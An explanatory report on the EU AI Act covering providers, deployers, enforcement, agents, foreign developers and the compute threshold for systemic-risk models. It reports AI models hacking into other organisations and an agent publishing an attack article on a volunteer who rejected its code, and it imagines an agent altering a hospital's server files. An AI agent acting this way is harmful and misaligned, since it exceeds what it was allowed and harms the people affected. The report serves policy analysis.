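# The EU AI Act, Autonomous Agents and Foreign Frontier Models: What the Law Covers and What Europe Can Enforce

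## What are Europe's AI safety rules, and whom do they bind?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its main duties take effect in stages up to August 2028. Some apply to companies that sell or use AI in Europe for sensitive purposes such as hiring or credit, and others to the developers of the most capable AI models, who are nearly all American or Chinese. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to investigate and fine those developers.

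Enforcement began days after OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations (Fortune, 2026). By October the question in Brussels was whether the Act could cope with AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps. According to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the rules "fully fit for purpose", and the EU's reason was that they force companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of fines or even bans. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, and the Dublin researcher Harshvardhan Pandit answered that the law leaves gaps in accountability for harm and that the Commission has too few people to enforce it.

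### Rules for systems and rules for models

When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it borrowed from EU product-safety law, under which a manufacturer checks a product against set requirements before selling it. That approach suits AI systems, meaning finished products and services. Late in the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

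A model is the trained core of an AI system, such as a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The Act's preamble treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the legal definition of a system, which covers any machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as content, recommendations or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual surroundings.

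The rules that apply to an AI system depend on its purpose. Article 5 bans a few practices, including social scoring and most software that infers employees' emotions at work. A system can be classed as high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be classed as high-risk if its maker intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration and essential services such as credit. Chatbots and generators of synthetic media face lighter rules, which require that people be told when they are talking to a machine or looking at an artificial image. Other systems face no specific requirements. The European Commission cites an estimate, made when the Act was proposed, that these would make up 85% of all systems.

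The Act's main requirements therefore apply to high-risk systems. Before selling such a system, the company behind it must show that it has managed the risks, used suitable data, documented the design, and made the system accurate, secure and open to human oversight. The company must also register the system in an EU database, and it remains responsible for the system's safety after the sale.

The rules for general-purpose models don't depend on a model's purpose, because such a model can serve many. Every developer must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used enough computation. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the systemic risks they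 find, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The European Commission's examples of systemic risk include chemical and biological attacks, large-scale cyberattacks and models that escape human control. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply.

### Provider and deployer

Suppose a software company in Munich sells a program that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The program runs on a language model that the company rents from an American lab. A bank in Madrid buys the program and uses it to fill vacancies.

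Two of these three companies are providers under the Act, meaning that they develop a model or system, or have it developed, and put it on the market under their own name, whether for money or free of charge. The American laboratory provides a general-purpose model. The Munich company provides an AI system, which is high-risk because Annex III covers software that filters job applications and evaluates candidates. The bank is a deployer because it uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. A private person who uses the same software at home has no deployer's duties.

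Once the high-risk rules apply, the bank will have to follow the instructions for use, put a competent person in charge of oversight, watch for problems, and tell applicants that an AI system helps make decisions about them. The Munich company has the harder task because it must answer for a ranking produced by a model it did not train. To address this, the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of the model inside it to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give.

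These roles depend on what a company does, so they can change. According to a guide in The National Law Review, a company that builds an AI system purely for internal use is a provider, and so is one that adapts an existing system to a high-risk purpose it wasn't meant for. If the bank bought a general office assistant and used it to rank candidates, the bank would take on the provider's duties for that use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then requires the original provider to give the new one documentation, a warning of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A bank that ignored such a statement could have a provider's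 duties while knowing very little of what a provider would know about the system.

### Who enforces what

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and no national authority shares that task. National market surveillance authorities, which already police product safety in each member state, supervise most AI systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the systems that EU institutions use, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. In the hiring example, the AI Office supervises the American model, while national authorities supervise the Munich company's program and the bank's use of it.

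Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises an AI system if its provider, or another firm in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying model. If the American laboratory sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would oversee both the tool and the model, while the bank would still answer to its national authority. The AI Office would also supervise an agent that a laboratory builds on its own model and sells directly. It also supervises AI built into the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU designates under its Digital Services Act. National authorities still supervise several kinds of system even where one company makes both the model and the system, including AI in regulated products, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice. A national authority that suspects a breach outside its own remit can ask the AI Office to look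 into it, and the Office then has four months to say whether it will act.

A scientific panel advises both levels. On 1 June 2026, the Commission appointed its 60 independent experts to two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They have experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of AI on society. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), each EU country and each associated state of the European Economic Area has one to three members, and at least 80% of the panel must come from those countries. Members must have no conflict of interest with AI companies and must publish a declaration of interests. The University of Cambridge says the members include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Hernández-Orallo of its Leverhulme Centre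 for the Future of Intelligence.

The panel advises on which models count as systemic risks and how to test them. Its strongest tool is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. A simple majority of members can issue one. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer if a third of the members back the request. The AI Office may refuse, and the panel cannot give orders or impose fines.

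### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties by the AI Office |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

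The original Act set the last two dates at August 2026 and August 2027, and the Digital Omnibus postponed them by sixteen and twelve months respectively. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first of the old deadlines. European Union lawmakers said the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were many of the national authorities meant to check compliance. The European standards bodies had already missed a deadline of August 2025.

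The Omnibus mainly postponed obligations, but it also gave the AI Office its wider remit over systems. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It narrowed what counts as a safety component, excluding software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. It also moved machinery from the Act's direct scope to the separate EU law on machines, simplified paperwork for small and medium-sized firms, and softened the duty to train staff in the use of AI.

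A high-risk system that is on the market before its deadline must meet the new requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the Munich company starts selling its hiring tool before December 2027 and doesn't change the design, it can keep selling the tool without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

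At the end of 2026, the parts of the Act in force are the bans, the disclosure rules and the duties on model developers. Only the duties on developers require anyone to test a powerful AI for dangerous behaviour. Until the high-risk rules take effect, Europe's protection against a misbehaving agent depends mostly on what the developer of the underlying model does, and that developer is usually outside the EU.

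### Where an agent fits

Gardhouse and colleagues define AI agents as systems that act independently to pursue complex goals, using outside tools, with limited human oversight. The hiring program would become one if the Munich company let it search the web for candidates, write to them and book interviews without a person approving each step. The Act does not define agents. The Digital Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems, as an example of emerging technology that no other code covers.

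The European Commission sees no need for a separate category for agents. It reasons in its guidance that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system because it usually has some kind of interface, so both sets of rules apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary in the same guidance. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, has been firmer in public. In April 2026 she placed agents "mainly" under the rules for general-purpose AI systems, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (2026). In June she argued that the law needs no update for agents because it is technology-neutral, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026).

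Her critics mostly agree that the Act covers agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati, in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026), accept that it applies in principle but argue that it falls short in practice. The problem is that the model rules are based on capability, with training computation as a rough proxy, and the system rules are based on intended purpose, while the harm an agent can do also depends on the tools, accounts and permissions it is given. The recruiting agent would be far more dangerous with access to the bank's entire mail server than with access to a single inbox, even though its model and purpose would be the same.

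Gardhouse and Oueslati describe an incident that is even harder to fit into the Act's categories. In February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw, a free program for operating agents, offered a contribution to a software project. When a volunteer rejected it, the agent wrote and published an article attacking him. Contributing code is not one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, so an agent built for that work would not be high-risk on that ground. If the person who set it running was a private individual acting for personal reasons, the Act gave that person no duties as a deployer. That leaves the developer of the model, who may not have known what the agent was doing.

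Responsibility is also weaker in ordinary commercial use. The firm that supplies an agent's browser or payment tool is usually neither a model provider nor a system provider, and the Act reaches it mainly through its contracts with makers of high-risk systems. The company that assembles the agent depends on what the model's developer chooses to disclose, and the developer cannot foresee every combination of tools customers will attach.

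The Commission has a partial answer to this. It can consider autonomy and tool use when deciding whether to designate a model as a systemic risk, and the high-risk rules require providers to manage risks continuously and monitor their systems after sale. These are real safeguards, but designation applies to the model before anyone knows which accounts a customer will let it use, and the high-risk rules cover only listed uses and regulated products and do not start until December 2027. California and New York instead place their heaviest duties on large developers as companies, whatever form their products take. This avoids many of the problems of classification, though Gardhouse and colleagues warn that it may miss a highly capable agent from a small firm.

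## When does a developer outside Europe fall under the law?

The AI Act applies to a developer, wherever it is based, if its model or system reaches the EU market. The Act can also apply to a system that never enters the EU if someone there uses its output. *Article 2* sets out this scope, and its first paragraph lists the seven groups the Act covers.

| Clause | Who falls under the Act |
|---|---|
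| (a) | Providers, wherever they are based, that place a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market or put a system into service there |
| (b) | Deployers based or located in the EU |
| (c) | Providers and deployers based outside the EU, where the output of their system "is used in the Union" |
| (d) | Importers and distributors of systems |
| (e) | Manufacturers that sell a system with their own product and under their own name |
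| (f) | Authorised representatives of providers from outside the EU |
| (g) | Affected people located in the EU |

Clauses (a) and (c) answer nearly every question about whether the law covers a foreign developer. Clause (a) covers models and systems, while clause (c) covers only systems. Suppose a consultancy in Toronto uses an American model to write a market report and emails it to a client in Lyon. The consultancy may fall under clause (c), because it deploys an AI system whose output is used in France. Clause (c) doesn't cover the model itself, so the American developer has duties for the model only if it has placed it on the EU market.

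### Output used in the Union

According to Recital 22 in the Act's preamble, clause (c) is meant to prevent companies from getting around the Act by moving work abroad, and to protect people in the EU. The recital's example is a European company that hires a contractor outside the EU for a task involving a high-risk AI system. The contractor uses the system to process data sent from the EU and returns the result, although nobody has sold or used the system in the EU.

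The bank in Madrid could do this by sending its job applications to a recruitment agency in Manila that uses software to rank the candidates. Under clause (c), the agency is a deployer and the software's maker is a provider, as they would be if both were in Spain. Their high-risk duties begin in December 2027, like those of the Munich company.

Clause (c) applies where the output "is used" in the Union, but the recital explaining it is narrower and refers to output "intended to be used" there. If the software's maker in Manila never expected a European client, the clause still covers it, though the recital arguably does not. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so a cautious company would follow the broader wording. That is hard in practice. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), a legal commentary for software developers, points out that a developer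 would have to foresee, while still building a system, whether anyone will later use its results in the EU.

The Act also has no detailed test of what "used" means. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study of organisations in four African countries, gives examples that probably qualify, such as a risk score calculated in Lagos for a European lender. It finds little official guidance on harder cases, including incidental access to an output, secondary use, and dashboards that a whole corporate group can see.

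It is also unclear whether the Act applies when a person reviews the system's output before it reaches the European client. The agency in Manila might have a recruiter look over the ranking and send it on as the recruiter's own. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which studies how companies might avoid the Act, suggests that this could cast doubt on whether the ranking is still an AI system's output. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* takes the opposite view, that an output may still be "used" if it informs or supports a human decision. The second reading fits the recital better, since a rule against circumvention would achieve little if companies could avoid it by having a person sign off on the output.

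A company that falls under clause (c) often has few duties as a result. A legal analysis published by Mondaq gives the example of a European group's Chinese subsidiary whose staff use a Chinese chatbot to write reports for the parent company. The subsidiary could well be a deployer under the Act, but it would have few duties unless it used the chatbot for something high-risk, such as evaluating employees in Europe.

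### Placing a model on the market

For developers of general-purpose models, everything depends on clause (a). A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges money. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list the ways in which this can happen:

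- through an application programming interface (API), by which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers
- through a cloud service, a software library or a public repository that offers the model for download
- as a physical copy, or as a copy on the customer's own computers
- inside a chatbot on a website or an app in an app store
- through some internal uses by the developer

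A developer can therefore fall under the law without sending the model itself to Europe. With an API or a chatbot, the model can stay on a server in Oregon while customers in the EU receive only its answers. A developer also can't avoid the model rules by selling only finished products. If it builds its model into its own assistant and offers the assistant in Europe, it has also placed the model on the market, and both sets of rules apply.

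The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines. Much of the list is also supported by the Act's preamble, which mentions libraries, APIs, downloads and physical copies.

The Act's rules on models apply only to the provider. In its published answers to questions about the Act, the European Commission gives the example of an employer that buys licences for its staff to use a model already on the EU market. The employer does not become the model's provider and does not have to check that the model complies.

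### When a developer excludes Europe

A model can also reach Europe through someone else's product. Suppose an American laboratory supplies a model to a software company in Toronto, which builds it into an assistant that it sells in the EU. According to the European Commission, the laboratory's model is on the EU market as soon as the assistant is. The laboratory is then the model's provider, even if it has never had a European customer.

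The laboratory can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover the model's distribution and use there, including its integration into systems meant for the EU. If the company in Toronto still sells its assistant in Europe, the Commission regards that company as the provider of both the model and the assistant.

This prevents a model from being in use across Europe with no provider. But it places the duties on a company that may be unable to perform them. The Toronto company did not train the model and may have no access to its inner workings, yet it would have to document how the model was trained and, if the model poses systemic risk, evaluate it and reduce the risks.

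The Toronto company could also challenge the legal basis in court. A provider must have developed the model or had it developed, and the company did neither. It could argue that the Commission has extended the definition, and the Commission could answer that the Act's purpose requires someone to be responsible for every model in use in the EU.

The guidelines give no example of a clear enough exclusion. A contract that forbids use in the EU, combined with a technical block on European users, would presumably qualify. A ban stated only in the terms of use would be much weaker if the laboratory kept accepting payments from European customers.

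### The authorised representative

Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint, in writing, an authorised representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market there. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 22 sets a separate requirement for foreign providers of high-risk systems, so a company that sells both a model and a high-risk system in Europe must meet both requirements.

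The representative must check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties. It must keep a copy of that documentation and the provider's contact details for ten years after the model's release. It must give the AI Office whatever is needed to show compliance when the Office makes a reasoned request. It must also cooperate in any action the authorities take over the model, including when another company has built the model into a product. The authorities may write to the representative instead of the provider, or to both.

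The representative must also end its appointment if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, and it must immediately tell the AI Office why. This warns the Office early, but it also removes the provider's contact in Europe just as a dispute begins.

A developer cannot escape the Act by not appointing a representative, because its duties come from placing the model on the market. If it releases a model without a required representative, it is in breach from the first day. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the appointment among the duties of model providers, all of which the Commission can now enforce with fines. But Article 54 does not make a model unavailable when its developer has no representative. In that case, the AI Office would have to deal directly with a company abroad.

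The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Mätzler infers from the requests that the Office expects providers to have appointed a representative by now. He is a partner in a firm that acts as a representative for such providers, so he sees the process up close but also has a commercial interest in it.

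### A US laboratory sells access to European customers

The clearest case is a laboratory in San Francisco that sells API access to companies in Paris and Warsaw. It supplies its model on the EU market in the course of business, so clause (a) applies. The laboratory is the model's provider and needs a representative in the EU. If a customer in Warsaw builds its own product on the model, it becomes the provider of that product, and the laboratory remains the provider of the model.

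The date the duties begin is less obvious, because models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission counts all versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. Pre-training is the main stage of training, which gives a model its general abilities. A release advertised as new in late 2026 may therefore count as an old model and have until August 2027 to comply. Outsiders often cannot tell, because the answer can depend on unpublished details of the training.

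### Weights on a public repository

Suppose a company in Singapore uploads a model's weights, the numbers set during training, to a public repository. The European Commission considers the model placed on the EU market when it is first uploaded for download there, even if the download is free. The company, not the repository's operator, is the provider.

The supply must still form part of a commercial activity. A company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services would find it hard to deny that the release is commercial. A university group that publishes a model alongside a research paper has a better argument that its release is not. The Commission has said only that an open-source release "can" place a model on the market. It also set aside some models trained by academic groups and non-profits purely for research when explaining how it chose its computing threshold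 for general-purpose models, calling them unrepresentative of the models that the Act should cover.

A licence that forbids use in the EU makes the case harder. The guidelines discuss exclusion for a developer that supplies a company outside the EU, but a public repository supplies everyone at once, and the guidelines do not settle whether a licence is then enough to exclude the EU. If it is not enough, the company in Singapore remains the provider despite its stated refusal. If it is enough, a European company that builds the model into a product becomes the model's provider. In that case, if a private person in Europe only downloads the weights and runs them at home, it is hard to name anyone who would have the provider's duties.

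### A model used only inside a foreign laboratory

If a laboratory in California trains a model and lets only its own staff use it, then on the ordinary meaning of the words it has not supplied the model to anyone, and so has not placed it on the EU market. The Act also exempts research and development before release.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, however, a developer places a model on the market by using it internally if that use is essential to something the developer supplies to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. Suppose the laboratory uses its unreleased model to decide which European customers to suspend for suspected fraud. That use affects people's rights in the EU, so on the Commission's reading the laboratory has placed the model on the market.

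The result is much less certain if the staff use the model to write code for the laboratory's next commercial product. The answer then depends on whether the model is "essential" to that product, and the guidelines do not explain that word. The Commission's published answers add that internal use counts "at least if" it meets one of the two conditions, which leaves room for a broader reading later. A laboratory could reply that the Act's definition requires supply, and that using its own model does not count as supplying it.

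*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a foreign developer could also fall under the Act through the rules for systems, if it deploys a system for its own purposes in the EU. Clause (a) covers providers that put a system into service, a term defined to include a provider's own use in the Union, and the Act does not expressly exclude internal use. An American laboratory whose engineers in Dublin work with an internal coding agent might therefore be covered. Clause (c) might apply too, if the agent runs in California and the engineers in Dublin use its output.

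Neither argument applies if the model, the staff and the results all stay in California. A laboratory in that position is probably outside the Act until it releases the model or starts using it in a way that affects Europeans.

### An agent abroad that acts on computers in Europe

Suppose a company in Texas runs an agent that searches the internet for security flaws. Nobody has told it to act in Europe, but it gets into a hospital's server in Ghent and alters files. No one in Europe has bought the agent, used it or asked for its results.

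Clause (a) does not apply to the agent, because nobody has supplied it in the EU or put it into service there. Clause (b) does not apply either, because the company deploying it is in Texas. That leaves clause (c), which applies if the agent's output "is used in the Union".

The agent produces an output when it sends a command that changes files on a server, because the Act's definition of an AI system includes decisions that can influence "physical or virtual environments". The argument for coverage is that this output takes effect in Belgium and that clause (c) does not require a European customer. Lawmakers also wrote the clause partly to protect people in the EU, and the hospital's patients need protection whether or not anyone in Europe ordered the agent's work.

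The argument against rests on the ordinary meaning of "used". The hospital suffers the effects of the commands but does not use them. In the recital's example, a European company asked for a result and received it. The recital also requires that the output be intended for use in the EU, and the company in Texas had no such intention.

The narrower reading is probably better for an agent that reaches Europe by accident. The case for coverage is stronger if the operator sends the agent there on purpose, for instance to negotiate by email with suppliers in Italy, who read its offers and act on them. Even then, the operator might have few obligations, because most duties for systems apply only to high-risk uses.

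The developer of the underlying model may be easier to reach than the operator. If it also sells the model in Europe, clause (a) already applies to it. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life, even when a customer runs an agent from Texas. If the developer has never offered the model in Europe and no one else has brought it in, clause (a) does not cover the developer either. On the narrower reading of clause (c), the Act would then apply to nobody involved in the attack on the hospital.

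## Which foreign models count as posing systemic risk?

A foreign developer with a model on the EU market must test it for dangerous behaviour only if the model counts as posing systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model counts if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

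Nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, so lawmakers added a shortcut based on training computation. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication or an addition. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* shows that the Digital Omnibus did not change this threshold. A lower threshold helps to decide whether the model rules apply at all. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

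*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using training compute as a first filter because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can check it. The paper also calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and most of the later dispute is about how imperfect it has become.

### Estimating the computation

For a large language model, a short formula gives a good approximation:

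C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of text from which the model learns). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

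Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. For these models, N is the number of parameters active per token, because idle parameters perform no operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active, according to boringbot's *DeepSeek V4 architecture deep dive*. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

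6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give about 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. At half their peak speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days. The European Commission accepts any method the provider believes is accurate within 30%. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes requiring both estimates, since a large mismatch between them can expose a false report.

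### Chinese and American models against the threshold

DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a 2026 model, comes close to the threshold. DeepSeek says it has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a technical profile, gives the token count as 33 trillion. With these figures, the formula gives 9.4 to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% to 6% below the threshold.

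This figure covers only pre-training, but later stages also count. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the computation for an earlier model, R1, on post-training. With the same share, V4-Pro's total would be about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. However, DeepSeek first trained separate expert models for different fields and then used them to teach a single final model, a technique called distillation. The Commission doesn't count the training of the "parent" models in distillation, so DeepSeek could argue that much of this work falls outside the total. Based on the public figures, V4-Pro could be above or below the threshold.

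For most other models, outsiders have to estimate the computation from less information. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and could not confidently rule out another 22. The table combines some of its estimates with the DeepSeek calculations.

| Model | Developer | Estimated FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | DeepSeek, China | 2.5 × 10^24 | Formula, pre-training only |
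| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | 3.3 × 10^24 | Formula, pre-training only |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek, China | 9.4–9.7 × 10^24 | Formula, pre-training only |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei, China | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance, China | 2.5 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu, China | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, US | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
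| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, US | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative; probably 0.5–2 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | xAI, US | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's approximate figure |

When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's training computation, Epoch AI estimates it by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose training computation is known. In tests on known models, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average and by as much as a factor of five. GLM-4-Plus would still be above the threshold if its estimate were 2.2 times too high, but not if it were five times too high.

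Even fewer estimates have been published for the leading models of 2026. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives the total sizes of two Chinese models, 1.1 trillion parameters for Kimi K2.6 and 754 billion for GLM-5.1, but the formula requires active parameters and training tokens. In Epoch AI's September 2026 overview, the largest known training run was still that of Grok 4, an American model from 2025, at fifty times the threshold.

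Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but that trend doesn't show how much any one model used. For example, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern of earlier GPT releases, but OpenAI did not follow it.

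The missing compute figures matter less for the most capable models. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first and second on the general capability index in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Models ranked that high match the most advanced models almost by definition, so they meet the legal test regardless of their training compute. Compute figures matter most for models somewhat behind them, including most of the Chinese ones.

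### Notification and rebuttal

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because companies reserve computing capacity well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run. The notification can therefore be due before the model exists. It must give the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explain the estimation method.

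The AI Office learns little about danger from this early warning, since there is nothing to test yet. Erben and colleagues suggest a fuller submission after training and another once the model is final. A foreign developer may also dispute when the duty to notify starts. When the rules took effect in 2025, the Commission asked providers training models "with a view to placing" them on the market to notify it early. A laboratory in Hangzhou that hasn't decided whether to offer its model in Europe could argue that it has nothing to notify yet.

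With its notification, the provider can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must prove this. The European Commission wants actual or forecast benchmark results and advises adding details of the model's design, data and expected use of tools. It won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, because the duties exist to manage such risks.

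Filing a rebuttal does not suspend those duties. If the Commission rejects the rebuttal, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

A rebuttal is most likely to succeed for a model that crossed the compute threshold some time after the leading models did. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a standard that rises with the technology, and it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A company that trained a similar model today would have to notify the Commission, but it could reasonably argue that the model is far from the frontier.

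### How a capable model can stay below the line

The opposite error, in which a highly capable model falls under the threshold, is more serious for safety. This can happen partly because of what the European Commission includes in the count.

| Computation | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other updates to the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including discarded samples | Yes |
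| Training earlier models whose weights go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Safety tests, and experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |

Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula correctly gives them a lower compute total. If V4-Pro used all of its 1.6 trillion parameters for every token, its pre-training would have taken about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, thirty times the threshold. But the lower total doesn't mean that the model is proportionally less capable, because the parameters left out for one token also store what the model has learned and can be used for other tokens.

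Distillation creates a larger gap. A laboratory might use 10^26 FLOP to train a model with 100 billion active parameters, then have it write a trillion tokens of private training data for a smaller model. Generating text takes only about two operations per active parameter for each token, so generating this data adds 2 × 10^23 FLOP to the smaller model's count, or 2% of the threshold. The 10^26 FLOP used to train the larger model don't count. The Commission's rule is practical, since a developer that learns from a competitor's model can't know how much compute was used to train it, but it lets a smaller model gain ability from a larger one with little added to its compute count.

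In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. The computation used for the resulting updates counts toward the model's FLOP total, and under the Commission's general rule the computation used for the attempts should count too. But Erben and colleagues find that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, can greatly improve specific abilities with little computation, and that computation is a poor predictor of performance on individual tasks. A dangerous skill, such as finding software flaws, could therefore grow sharply while the FLOP total barely rose.

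The threshold does not include computation performed when a model is used, because the preamble covers only activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment". This leaves out the lengthy reasoning that models such as OpenAI's o1 do before answering, and the thousands of steps an agent may work through on one task. Because o1 relies on such reasoning, Epoch AI declined to infer its training computation from its benchmark scores.

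Training methods also improve each year, so a model trained with the same number of FLOPs is more capable now than when lawmakers chose the threshold. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, traces the problem to the choice of a single number, which departed from the technology-neutral approach of the Act's original rules for AI systems.

### Whether designation closes the gap

The Commission's answer to these problems is its power to designate a model that falls below the threshold. Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces, lists what it must consider:

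- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training computation, or stand-ins such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, scalability and access to tools
- its reach in the EU market, with high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users
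- the number of registered end users

The annex does not weight these criteria, so the Commission has wide discretion. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". In principle, the criteria cover every way around the threshold, since an evaluation would detect skills gained through distillation, reinforcement learning or long reasoning.

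How capable a model must be is harder to settle. Article 51 requires capabilities or impact "equivalent" to those of the most advanced models. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the best cyber abilities of any open-weight model and matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Z.ai could argue that a model half a year behind the leaders isn't equivalent to them. To defend a broader reading of "equivalent", the Commission could cite *Recital 111*, which compares a candidate with the models "captured by the set threshold". That is a much lower standard because the group includes models from 2023.

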